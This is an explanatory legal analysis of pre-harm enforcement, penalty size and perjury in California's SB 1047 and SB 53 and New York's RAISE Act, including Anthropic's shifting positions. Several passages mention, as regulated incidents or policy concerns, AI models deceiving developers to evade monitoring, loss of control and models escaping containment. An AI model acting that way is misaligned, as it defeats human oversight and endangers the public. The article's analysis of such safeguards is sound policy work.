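# Suits before harm, penalty size and perjury in frontier AI bills: SB 1047, SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

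## The three bills and the duties they enforce

SB 1047, SB 53 and the RAISE Act are state bills on the safety of frontier AI models, the largest and most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the first two for California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, and signed the much narrower SB 53 on September 29, 2025. State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assemblymember Alex Bores wrote New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature, and signed the amendments in March 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

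The sponsors were concerned about rare and very large harms, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or attacking a power grid. A lawsuit that begins after such an event comes too late for most of its victims. All three bills therefore put duties on developers well before anything goes wrong, such as writing a safety plan. They then have to settle what happens if a developer ignores a duty and no injury or damage has yet resulted. Pre-harm enforcement is legal action by the state at that point.

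### The parts of an enforcement clause

An enforcement clause has four parts: the duty, the event that lets the state sue (the trigger), the remedy a court may order, and the party exposed to it. The largest penalty in the final, August 2024 text of SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), illustrates all four. The duty was to follow the act's safety rules. The trigger was a violation that "causes death or bodily harm to another human", harms or steals property, or amounts to "an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The remedy was a payment of up to 10 percent of the cost of the model's computing power, and the party exposed was the developer, normally a company. Changing one part can change the whole clause. For example, if the trigger had been "any violation", the same penalty would have applied to a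 company whose only fault was a missing document.

A civil penalty is money that a court orders a violator to pay to the state, without a criminal conviction. Unlike damages, it does not compensate a victim, so a court can impose it before anyone is harmed if the statute allows it.

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it, such as withdrawing a model. The California Legislature's July 3, 2024 draft of SB 1047 would have allowed orders "to modify, implement a full shutdown, or delete the covered model". A company that earns most of its income from one model could easily lose more from such an order than from the penalty.

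None of the three bills made it a crime to build or release a dangerous model. The criminal liability in SB 1047 came from perjury. Its first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required a signed certification to the government under penalty of perjury, so a signer who knowingly made a false statement could be prosecuted and, if convicted, sent to prison.

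An attorney general is a state's chief lawyer, whom voters elect in both California and New York. The attorney general investigates companies and sues them in the state's name. Under SB 53, only the attorney general can sue for the civil penalty, and the RAISE Act gives private citizens no right to sue over violations. In practice, a breach of either law has consequences only if the attorney general decides to act.

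### SB 1047: reasonable care, audits and a shutdown switch

In California, a bill's "sponsors" are the outside groups that promote it. SB 1047's sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for a June hearing. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed the bill.

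SB 1047 applied to developers of covered models, which were chiefly models trained with more than 10^26 operations (additions, multiplications and the like) at a compute cost above $100 million. A company that retrained an existing covered model also counted as a developer if the retraining used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. In June 2024 the committee's staff described the targeted models as "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist".

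The developer had to prevent critical harm, which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human oversight, as well as other comparably serious harms. It excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

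Under the final text of SB 1047, a developer's duties began before training. It had to secure the model against theft and misuse, and be able to fully shut down training and every copy it controlled. It also had to write a "safety and security protocol" detailed enough for an outsider to check whether the company was following it. The protocol had to set out how the developer would test for critical harm and when it would shut the model down. The developer then had to publish a redacted copy and show the attorney general the full one on request.

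Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause critical harm, keep records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to put safeguards in place. It could not release the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. From 2026 it also had to hire an independent auditor every year and submit an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior. It had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours.

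Reasonable care is the ordinary negligence standard: the care a reasonable person would take in the same situation. It is not a guarantee of safety, and a careful developer could comply and still see its model contribute to a disaster. The final text gave courts four things to weigh:

- the quality of the safety protocol
- how faithfully the developer had followed it
- how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models
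- how rigorously the developer had investigated and managed the risks

These were "relevant but not conclusive", so a judge would still have had to decide how much testing is enough for a technology with few settled standards, quite possibly before any accident had occurred.

Both houses passed SB 1047 in late August 2024 by margins of about three to one, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, both from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Newsom vetoed it a month later. Foley & Lardner, a law firm, singled out his concern about which models the bill covered.

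### SB 53: publish a plan and follow it

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, whose *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* came out on June 17, 2025. SB 53 was Wiener's attempt to turn its recommendations into law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), written for a September hearing, called the bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, which had also sponsored SB 1047, sponsored SB 53 with the Secure AI Project. The AI developer Anthropic supported it. The Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed it. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed it unless the legislature amended it further, though the committee noted that some groups might not have had time to update their positions after the latest amendments.

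The signed law, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), defines two tiers of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had over $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

The main duty falls on large frontier developers, which must write, publish and comply with a safety protocol, which the law calls a "frontier AI framework". It must explain the company's approach to ten subjects, including the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could become catastrophic, the use of outside evaluators, the protection of unreleased models from theft, and the risks of using a model inside the company. The law lets the company set the thresholds and choose the safeguards but then binds it to its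 own plan, so a vague plan is harder to break than a precise one.

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new model, giving basic information such as its release date and intended uses. Large developers must also include summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk and regularly send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of the risks from internal use. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds.

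All frontier developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such an incident usually involves actual death, injury or catastrophe. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Developers also may not make false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

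SB 53 omits SB 1047's general duty of reasonable care, its ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, its requirement that developers be able to shut a model down, and its mandatory audits. SB 53's penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, though some of its duties also cover smaller ones. A smaller developer that fails to report an incident therefore breaks the law but faces no penalty under that clause.

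### The RAISE Act: two laws under one name

New York's bill began close to SB 1047 and ended close to SB 53. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) included annual audits and whistleblower protections when Gounardes introduced it on March 27, but the version the Senate passed on June 12 had neither. In *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, his statement that day, Gounardes (2025) compared the bill's safety plans to a car's seatbelts and airbags.

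The June 2025 version of the RAISE Act applied to "large developers", meaning those that had trained at least one frontier model and spent over $100 million in total on computing power for such models. Universities doing academic research were exempt. Before deploying a model, a large developer had to write and publish a safety protocol, keep its test records and put appropriate safeguards in place. It could not deploy the model if doing so would still create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. New York defined critical harm as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction or through crimes that a model commits without meaningful human intervention. Developers had 72 hours to disclose a safety incident.

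Hochul signed this version on December 19, 2025, through a chapter amendment. In this New York practice, the governor signs a bill on condition that the legislature later passes agreed changes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she objected in her signing memorandum to broad obligations "without adequate specificity", and the changes aligned the act with California's.

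They did so by repealing the whole article and replacing it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended in March 2026, copies SB 53's definitions, including the $500 million revenue test, and most of its duties nearly word for word. It no longer includes the duty to hold back a model that poses an unreasonable risk.

New York's law still differs from California's in several ways. A New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California asks how it "approaches" them; it is unclear whether a court would give this difference any weight. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the deadline for reporting incidents is still 72 hours in New York, compared with 15 days in California, and that New York lacks whistleblower protection. New York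 also has a new office in its Department of Financial Services, which can write rules and add reporting requirements. Large frontier developers must file an ownership and contact statement with the office and pay a share of its costs.

### Timeline

- **February 7, 2024:** Wiener introduces SB 1047.
- **May 21, 2024:** The California Senate passes it.
- **August 15, 2024:** The bill advances to the Assembly floor with amendments that, as Tech Policy Press summarizes them, drop the perjury provision and narrow the attorney general's powers before harm.
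- **August 28–29, 2024:** Both houses pass the final text.
- **September 29, 2024:** Newsom vetoes SB 1047.
- **January 7, 2025:** Wiener introduces SB 53, by the dates in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).
- **March 27, 2025:** Gounardes introduces the RAISE Act in the New York Senate.
- **June 12, 2025:** The New York Senate passes it.
- **September 13, 2025:** SB 53 clears the California legislature.
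- **September 29, 2025:** Newsom signs SB 53.
- **December 19, 2025:** Hochul signs the RAISE Act.
- **January 1, 2026:** SB 53 takes effect.
- **March 27, 2026:** Hochul signs the amended RAISE Act.
- **January 1, 2027:** The RAISE Act takes effect.

### The versions compared

Where a row gives two maximum penalties, the higher one is for repeat violations. "Compute cost" is the market price of the computing power used for training. The table leaves out a July 2025 draft of SB 53, which had a $10 million maximum, and the smaller penalties for particular breaches, such as New York's $1,000 a day for a missing ownership filing.

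| Version | Trigger | Maximum penalty | Perjury |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, introduced February 2024 | Penalty: any violation. Injunction: harm or imminent risk | 10% / 30% of development cost, excluding labor | Yes |
| SB 1047, amended July 2024 | Penalty: any violation. Injunction: harm or imminent risk | 10% / 30% of compute cost | Yes |
| SB 1047, final text, August 2024 | Penalty: harm or imminent risk. Injunction: any violation | 10% / 30% of compute cost | No |
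| SB 53, signed September 2025 | Four listed breaches, no harm needed | $1 million per violation | No |
| RAISE Act, introduced March 2025 | Any violation | 5% / 15% of total compute cost | No |
| RAISE Act, passed June 2025 | Any violation | $10 million / $30 million | No |
| RAISE Act, amended March 2026 | Four listed breaches, no harm needed | $1 million / $3 million | No |

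## When SB 1047 let the attorney general sue before any harm

From its introduction in February 2024 to its final text in August, SB 1047 let California's attorney general sue a developer whose violation had hurt nobody, but the remedies available changed between drafts. In early July, the attorney general could seek a penalty before any harm, but could get the model withdrawn only if it had already done harm or posed an imminent risk. By the end of August, the attorney general could seek a court order at any time, but could seek the main penalty only after harm or when there was an imminent risk.

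### The July 3 draft

On July 3 the drafters replaced one enforcement clause with another. Online copies that lose the strikethrough print both in a row, so the draft is easy to misread. The clause that counted, in the California Legislature's July 3 text, began with a list of unlawful acts. The first was a developer's failure to comply with "any of the requirements" of the section that set out its safety duties. The attorney general could sue over any breach and ask for:

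- a civil penalty of up to a set share of the model's compute cost, for violations from January 1, 2026
- an injunction, or a declaration by the court that the developer had broken the law
- damages, including extra damages meant as punishment
- legal fees and "any other relief that the court deems appropriate"

Only the second item had a condition about harm. A court could grant it only for a model that "has caused death or bodily harm to another human", has caused theft of or harm to property, or "constitutes an imminent risk or threat to public safety". The penalty had no such condition, so a developer that wrote a safety protocol and then ignored it could owe the state money before any harm occurred.

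The deleted clause, from June 20, worked almost the same way. It applied the harm condition to injunctions and to deletion of the model, but it put "an order for the full shutdown of a covered model" in a separate paragraph that the condition did not cover. Read literally, it would have let a court shut down a harmless model. This was probably a drafting mistake, because that month staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described shutdown as available only after harm or when there was an imminent risk. The July text expressly applied the condition to shutdown.

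The July arrangement makes some sense. It seems reasonable to require a stronger reason for a shutdown than for a penalty, because a shutdown takes a product away from everyone who uses it, while a penalty costs the company money.

### The final text

Section 22606 of the California Legislature's final text still let the attorney general sue "for a violation of this chapter", but it moved the harm condition from injunctions to penalties. It cut the paragraph on injunctions to "Injunctive or declaratory relief", with no condition and no mention of shutdown or deletion. This arrangement also makes sense, because it limits the state to preventive relief until there is harm to punish.

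The condition also changed. The July text required that the model had caused harm, while the final text required that the violation had caused the harm or created the risk. Suppose a model helped a thief rob a bank, and its developer had also filed its annual statement late. The July text would have let a court restrict the model because it had contributed to a theft. The final text would not have allowed a penalty for the late statement, because the lateness did not cause the robbery.

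One injury or any "harm to property" was enough, even if it was not a critical harm. The attorney general would still have had to trace it to a breach of duties that the drafters wrote with catastrophes in mind. The bill did not define "imminent", and it is unclear whether that word limited only "risk" or "threat" as well. If a court decided that it limited only "risk", the court could have imposed penalties quite early, even for a threat that was not imminent.

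Some smaller penalties did not depend on harm. Operators of large computing clusters who failed to check their customers faced fixed fines, as did auditors who knowingly misrepresented their findings. A developer that retaliated against a whistleblower faced an existing penalty under the state's Labor Code. But before harm or imminent risk, the state's only serious tool for enforcing a developer's main safety duties was an injunction.

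In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin wrote that California courts grant injunctions only against wrongful acts that threaten irreparable injury, a bar he called "high but reachable when truly necessary". Calvin worked for one of the bill's sponsors and had a reason to make the attorney general's new power sound modest. The bar may be lower when the government sues. In *IT Corp. v. County of Imperial* (1983), a county was enforcing an ordinance that specifically provided for injunctions. The California Supreme Court held that if the county was likely to win, the judge should presume that the potential harm to the public outweighed the harm to the defendant, unless the defendant showed otherwise. An attorney general suing under SB 1047 could have asked for the same presumption.

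### A developer that skips its tests

Suppose a company trains a covered model in 2026. The company promises in its safety protocol that, before release, outside biologists will test whether the model can help a novice make a dangerous virus, and a security team will test whether it can attack a power grid. A competitor is about to launch, so the company skips both tests and releases the model. A year later, the model has hurt nobody, and an employee tells the attorney general that the company skipped the tests.

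Skipping the tests violates both texts, because both require the developer to ensure that its protocol "is implemented as written". Under the July text, the attorney general only has to prove that the company skipped the tests. The court can then impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the model's compute cost, but it cannot order the company to withdraw the model.

Under the final text, a court could not impose that penalty unless the violation created an imminent risk. This would be hard to prove after a year without harm, because the best evidence would have come from the tests the company never ran. A company that tested its model, saw alarming results and released it anyway would be easier to penalize than one that ran no tests.

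The attorney general could instead ask for an order to run the tests, perhaps with a halt to distribution until they are finished. The Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047: What You Need to Know* (2024) gives similar examples, such as making a developer fix an "egregious vulnerability". If the company ran the tests before the hearing and the model passed, the court would have little left to order. The company would have paid for tests it already had to run, its own lawyers and possibly the state's.

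| The state asks for | July 3, 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| A penalty for skipping the tests | Yes | Only if the violation creates an imminent risk |
| An order to run the tests | Only if the model poses an imminent risk | Yes, if the ordinary grounds for an injunction exist |
| An order to withdraw the model | Only if the model poses an imminent risk | Yes, if the ordinary grounds for an injunction exist |
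| Legal fees | Yes | Yes |

The final text therefore did little to deter a company that expected to fix its violations once someone noticed them. It was more of a deterrent to one that feared a court order taking away its main product for a few months, if judges were willing to grant such orders.

In *Guide to SB 1047*, Zvi Mowshowitz supported the bill but called withholding serious fines until after large harms "rather scary". He expected most of the benefit before harm to come from publicity, because developers would have to publish their plans and test results, and outsiders could complain about bad ones. Publicity helps only if somebody notices the missing tests, which in this example took a year and required a whistleblower.

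### What supporters and opponents said about the clause

Several people who set out to correct false claims about SB 1047 got this clause wrong themselves.

Wiener (2024) wrote on July 1 to Y Combinator, a startup accelerator, and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, to object to "inaccurate, inflammatory statements" about his bill. He assured them that the attorney general could sue "if and only if" a developer failed to test its model or reduce catastrophic risk "and if a catastrophe then occurs". This was false under the June 20 draft, then current, which allowed a suit whenever the attorney general found "that a person is violating this chapter". An injunction required only an imminent risk, and from 2026 the draft allowed penalties without any harm.

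Andreessen Horowitz (2024) replied on August 2 and made the opposite mistake. The firm wrote that the attorney general could obtain a shutdown or deletion of a model, and that startups "may suddenly lose access" if the attorney general ordered one. It didn't mention that, under the July text, only a court could order a shutdown, and only after harm or when there was an imminent risk. The firm was right that the penalties were new and potentially large, and it could have added that they required no harm.

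On September 27, two days before the veto, the think tank Brookings published its own list of corrections, *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024). It said the attorney general could now sue only "once critical harm is imminent or has already occurred". That is roughly true of the main penalty, although a harm much smaller than a critical harm could also trigger it. It is false of suits in general, because the final text allowed injunctions against any violation. A month earlier, the Future of Life Institute had correctly described the clause as allowing no penalties before harm or imminent risk, but allowing injunctions sooner.

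These errors matter because pre-harm enforcement was one of the main points in dispute. Anyone who relied on Wiener's letter in July would have thought Anthropic was objecting to a power that did not exist.

### Anthropic's case for waiting

Anthropic (2024) wrote to the chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee on July 23, offering to support SB 1047 if the legislature amended it. Its first objection was to "broad pre-harm enforcement". As the company said, the July text let the state sue for large penalties "even if no actual harm has occurred".

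Anthropic's main argument was that nobody yet knew which safety measures worked. It had published its own safety protocol, the Responsible Scaling Policy, less than a year earlier. Its leaders had spent months drafting the policy, but the first product launch under it still "uncovered many ambiguities". If Anthropic could not say exactly what its own policy required, a court would presumably struggle too. Anthropic also feared that detailed rules would lock the industry into poor practices, since companies would keep running the tests that the law rewarded even after better ones existed.

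Anthropic also doubted that the state would choose well. The July draft would have created a Frontier Model Division to issue guidance on safety and advise the attorney general on possible violations. Anthropic pointed out that the division's staff would have no firsthand experience of building frontier models, and warned that the division might follow its own "opinions or political agenda".

Developers had to "consider" the guidance but did not have to obey it. *Setting the Record Straight*, a defense of the bill against criticism from Democrats in Congress, made the same point about federal guidance and added that NIST, the federal standards agency, had published detailed recommendations in July 2024. Their publication answers the complaint that no guidance existed, but it does not resolve Anthropic's main concern, which was whether the recommended measures prevent catastrophes.

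Anthropic wanted the bill to rely on deterrence instead. Companies would write their own protocols, and the state would not judge the contents. If a catastrophe followed and a weakness in the protocol had materially contributed to it, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model. Companies would have a financial reason to find out what works, and those that doubted the risk could ignore it "at their own peril".

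Anthropic proposed keeping pre-harm enforcement for three situations: a failure to "develop, publish, or implement" a protocol, materially false statements about one, and imminent catastrophic risks. The developer in the example above failed to implement its protocol, so under Anthropic's proposal the state could have acted against it without waiting for harm. The final text did not allow the main penalty in that case. Brookings wrote that Anthropic had requested this change, but the legislature limited penalties for broken promises more than the company's letter had asked.

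Anthropic would have had to obey the bill, so it had an interest in weaker enforcement. Its argument still deserves an answer, because a rule that requires the wrong test wastes money and may give people false confidence.

### When liability is not enough

Economists had studied this choice long before AI. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared making people pay for the harm they cause with making them follow safety rules in advance. Four considerations decide which works better:

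- who knows more about the risk, the company or the government
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it might cause
- whether it might escape a lawsuit altogether
- how much each system costs to run

The first consideration usually favors liability, and it is essentially Anthropic's argument. The fourth often favors liability too, since courts get involved only when something goes wrong, while regulators have to check everyone. The second and third favor rules set in advance, and both are serious problems for frontier AI.

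Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it cannot pay what a court orders. Suppose a developer is worth $20 billion, and another $50 million of safety testing would cut the chance of a $200 billion catastrophe from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. For society, this is worth 0.001 × $200 billion, or $200 million, so the developer should run the tests. But the developer cannot lose more than its $20 billion, so its own expected saving is 0.001 × $20 billion, or $20 million, which is less than the tests cost. It would skip them even if it understood the risk perfectly and knew it would lose in court.

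If testing lowers the probability of a disaster by *p*, the expected gain to a company with assets *A* is *p* times the smaller of *A* and the harm, *H*. Once *H* exceeds *A*, additional harm gives the company no further reason to prevent the disaster.

This problem arises only for some critical harms. A company that can spend over $100 million on computing power for one model may well be able to pay for $500 million in damage, the bottom of SB 1047's range. It could not pay for a pandemic, so liability works worst for the disasters that most worried the bill's supporters.

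Some harms, such as the spread of a virus, also cannot be undone. The threat of punishment can prevent them only by deterring managers beforehand, and those managers may think the disaster will never happen. Senator Scott Wiener made a less technical version of this argument in a statement from his office after the veto, when he urged the state to build safeguards "while we still have an opportunity to act before a catastrophe occurs".

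A developer might also escape a suit if nobody can show that its model was involved. To make this less likely, the final text of SB 1047 required developers to take reasonable care to ensure that people could trace a model's actions back to it. But tracing seems much harder when a terrorist has used several models and deleted the records.

Ordinary liability law also has gaps. Andreessen Horowitz argued in its August letter that developers' existing liability is limited, because most users have contracts with them and California courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses between contracting parties. The firm was criticizing SB 1047 for creating new liability, but these limits are also a reason not to rely on existing liability law.

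*Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by law professor Gabriel Weil, proposes a partial solution to this problem through liability rules. When a model causes a modest harm that could have been much worse, Weil would let courts add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took. The developer would then pay for the risk of catastrophe while it is still solvent. This works only if smaller accidents come first, and they might not.

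The Future of Life Institute (2026) has proposed a model law with strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm its AI model causes even if the developer was careful. The group argues that this gives developers "a powerful incentive to make their models safe before release". Victims would not have to prove negligence, which is difficult. But strict liability cannot make a bankrupt company pay, so it does not solve the problem in the numerical example.

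None of this shows that regulators would choose the right tests. In its later analysis of SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted a warning that acting early on limited evidence "might turn out to be ineffective or unnecessary", while waiting could make it impossible to reduce the risk at all. But a state can penalize a company for breaking its own promises without knowing which promises are best. It only has to show that the company said it would run a test and did not. The July text penalized this violation along with much vaguer ones, such as a lack of "reasonable safeguards". Anthropic's objection is strong only against the vague duties, but the final text removed penalties before harm or imminent risk for the specific ones too.

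### What remained in August

Anthropic (2024) wrote again on August 21, this time to Governor Newsom. It described the amended bill as "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill" and thought the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", though Anthropic was not certain. It listed two places where the bill still allowed enforcement before harm.

The amendments abolished the Frontier Model Division but let another state agency issue binding rules for auditors, who would check compliance with the whole bill, including the duty of reasonable care. Anthropic thought this would probably turn out fine but found the wording ambiguous. The wording mattered because each audit report had to list any violations the auditor found, and the attorney general could demand an unredacted copy. An auditor's opinion about reasonable care could therefore have become evidence for an injunction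 before any harm, even though no regulator had told the developer what to do.

The other was the injunction. Anthropic wrote that the attorney general "retains broad authority to enforce the entire bill via injunctive relief", and called this "a vector for overreach". "Retains" is misleading, because the authority to seek an injunction against any violation was new. The July text allowed injunctions only after harm or on imminent risk. Anthropic was right that the amendments had narrowed pre-harm enforcement overall, since they removed the largest penalties, but they had also expanded the state's power to seek injunctions.

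### Two to three years later

In the August letter, Anthropic said prescriptive rules could make more sense later, "perhaps in as little as 2-3 years", once the industry had better-established practices. It compared this with aircraft and cars, where detailed safety rules are normal. That period opened in August 2026 and runs to August 2027.

In 2024 Anthropic wanted the state to leave the contents of safety plans alone until after a catastrophe, but in June 2026 it asked Congress to require independent safety testing of the most powerful models before release and to let the government block or delay dangerous releases, as Quartz (2026) reported. The proposal would cover models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's main threshold, if the developer had over $500 million in AI revenue or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development.

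Anthropic explained the change mainly by pointing to what models can now do. According to its *Policy on the AI Exponential*, its model Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities in 2026, including some in every major operating system and browser. This fits another forecast in the August 2024 letter, that AI systems might allow serious misuse in as little as one to three years, but it does not show that developers have learned to prevent that misuse.

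Loss of control over AI models appears to remain an unsolved problem. In a 2026 letter published by Senator Scott Wiener's office, lawmakers including Wiener, Bores and Gounardes called recent AI behavior "a warning shot" and worried that researchers "cannot reliably prevent their models from going rogue". They asked the companies to agree on a pace of development that third parties could verify. These lawmakers already wanted stronger rules, so their letter is weak evidence about the state of the science. But Anthropic also listed loss of control among the risks that its June proposal should address, which it probably would not have done if the problem were solved.

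On this evidence, checking has probably matured faster than prevention. It now seems realistic to require a developer to have its model tested and to follow its own plan. It is much less clear that anyone could specify tests and safeguards that make a model safe, as aviation rules specify how to build an aircraft. The 2024 argument that the science is immature is still a reason not to write detailed rules of that kind, but it is now a weak one for not penalizing a developer that skips its own tests.

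Anthropic's two forecasts also create a problem for its original approach. If dangerous capabilities arrive before reliable safeguards, there is a period when the state does not know what to require and cannot safely wait for harm. An injunction pausing a release is useful then because it gives everyone time to learn more.

### The imminent-risk test in Anthropic's 2026 draft

In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarized the draft's conditions for blocking a model. The risk would have to be foreseeable and imminent, involve over $1 billion in damage or the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department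 would have to prove all this to a federal court, and no other agency or official could suspend a model.

Anthropic also used the word "imminent" in its first letter about SB 1047, where it proposed keeping pre-harm enforcement for "imminent, catastrophic risks to public safety". The October test is harder to meet than the injunction clause in the July or final text of SB 1047. In the July 2024 text, a single injury or an imminent threat of any size was enough for an injunction, and in the final text any violation was. Under the October draft's blocking power, the company in the earlier example could skip its tests and keep selling its model unless Commerce showed that a disaster of the required size was imminent. The best evidence of that would again be the tests the company had skipped.

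Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that, under the draft, the judge would rule "without deference" to Commerce or to independent evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking the model would harm its developer, its users and the public. Calvin, by then general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft does not tell the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model available. A judge might consider that harm anyway, but a list that mentions only the harms of blocking a model makes it easier to refuse to block it.

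Critics had two further complaints:

- **Evaluators.** The draft requires independent evaluators, but they could certify themselves and take payment from the developers they assess. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects them to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.
- **State law.** The draft would override some state AI laws and, on Hashim's reading, stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that it would probably make a dangerous model harder to block than it is now.

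Hashim compared Anthropic's draft unfavorably with the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. The US House of Representatives' *The FRONTIER Act* (2026) counts loss of control and the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) as critical safety incidents, even if no one has been hurt. But Hashim credited Anthropic's draft with better provisions on company security and on models that escape containment.

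There is a reasonable case for a demanding test, because a government that can block any model it calls risky can also use that power against a company it dislikes. Hashim himself describes Anthropic as a target of "a capricious executive branch". Requiring a court's approval protects against this, but both versions of SB 1047 required that too. The imminence requirement and the billion-dollar threshold are additional restrictions that make the power least useful early on, when a pause would do the most good.

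An Anthropic spokesperson said the draft contained "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). After several days of criticism, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that future proposals would address some of the other objections.

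## What California and New York can now enforce without harm

SB 53 lets California seek a civil penalty from a developer that breaks the law's main safety duties, even if the violation has hurt nobody and no disaster is imminent. The legislature had removed this power from SB 1047 in August 2024. SB 53's duties are much narrower than SB 1047's, however. It penalizes missing documents, false statements, unreported incidents and broken promises, but it does not penalize a company merely because its model is too dangerous to release. New York's RAISE Act included such a penalty when the legislature passed it in June 2025, but the March 2026 amendments removed it before the law took effect.

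### The four violations in SB 53

Section 22757.15 of the signed law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), lists four violations for which the attorney general can seek a penalty from a large frontier developer. The state can sue even if the violation caused no harm, though harm may affect how much the company pays because the amount depends on "the severity of the violation".

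A developer violates the law if it fails to "publish or transmit a compliant document". The required documents are its safety protocol, any material change to the protocol, a transparency report with each new model, and regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally. Because the document must be "compliant", a company cannot satisfy the law by posting a blank page, and a protocol that omits one of the ten required subjects is presumably a violation even if the company publishes it on time. The law is less clear about how much the protocol must contain on each subject. Staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these disclosures" and only requires developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk. On that reading, a company could cover the subject of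 outside evaluators by writing that it never uses them.

A company also violates the law if it makes a "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from its models, its management of that risk, or its compliance with its own protocol. Reasonable statements made in good faith are exempt. The rule covers statements outside official documents, so a blog post or an interview could count. The state does not have to show that anyone believed the statement or lost money because of it.

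Failing to report a critical safety incident is a violation even if the failure causes no further harm. But most reportable incidents already involve serious harm. A developer has to report the theft of a model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury", and the same is true of losing control of a model. A catastrophe that destroys over $1 billion in property is reportable even if nobody is hurt, but the report comes after the damage. The only incident a developer must report before any such harm is a model deceiving the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, and then only under conditions that turned out to matter in 2026. The reporting rule is therefore the least useful of the four for preventing harm.

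Finally, a developer violates the law if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", meaning its safety protocol. This covers the company in the earlier example that skipped its promised tests. Under the final text of SB 1047, the state could have obtained the main penalty for this only if there was harm or an imminent risk. In this one respect SB 53 is stronger than SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, although SB 53's maximum penalty is much smaller.

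SB 53 is also weaker because its penalty clause does not provide for injunctions. The attorney general cannot use it to make the company run the missing tests or withdraw the model in the meantime. However, California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits "unlawful" business practices and lets courts order a company to stop them, and SB 53 states that its duties "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law". The attorney general could argue that a breach of SB 53 is an unlawful practice and ask for an injunction under that law. Courts do not appear to have ruled on this yet.

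### Promises that companies write themselves

SB 53 leaves the contents of a safety protocol largely to the company, so the wording determines what the state can enforce. Suppose three developers write about biological testing:

- "Before each release, five outside biologists will test the model for ten days."
- "We will carry out biological testing appropriate to the model's capabilities."
- "We may consult outside experts on biological risks."

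The developer with the most specific protocol runs the greatest legal risk, even if it is also the safest. A developer that promises to hire five biologists breaks its protocol if it hires four. To penalize one that promises "appropriate" testing, the attorney general would have to persuade a judge that its testing was inadequate, which is close to the argument about reasonable care that SB 53 was supposed to avoid. A developer that says it "may" consult experts can consult none without breaking its protocol.

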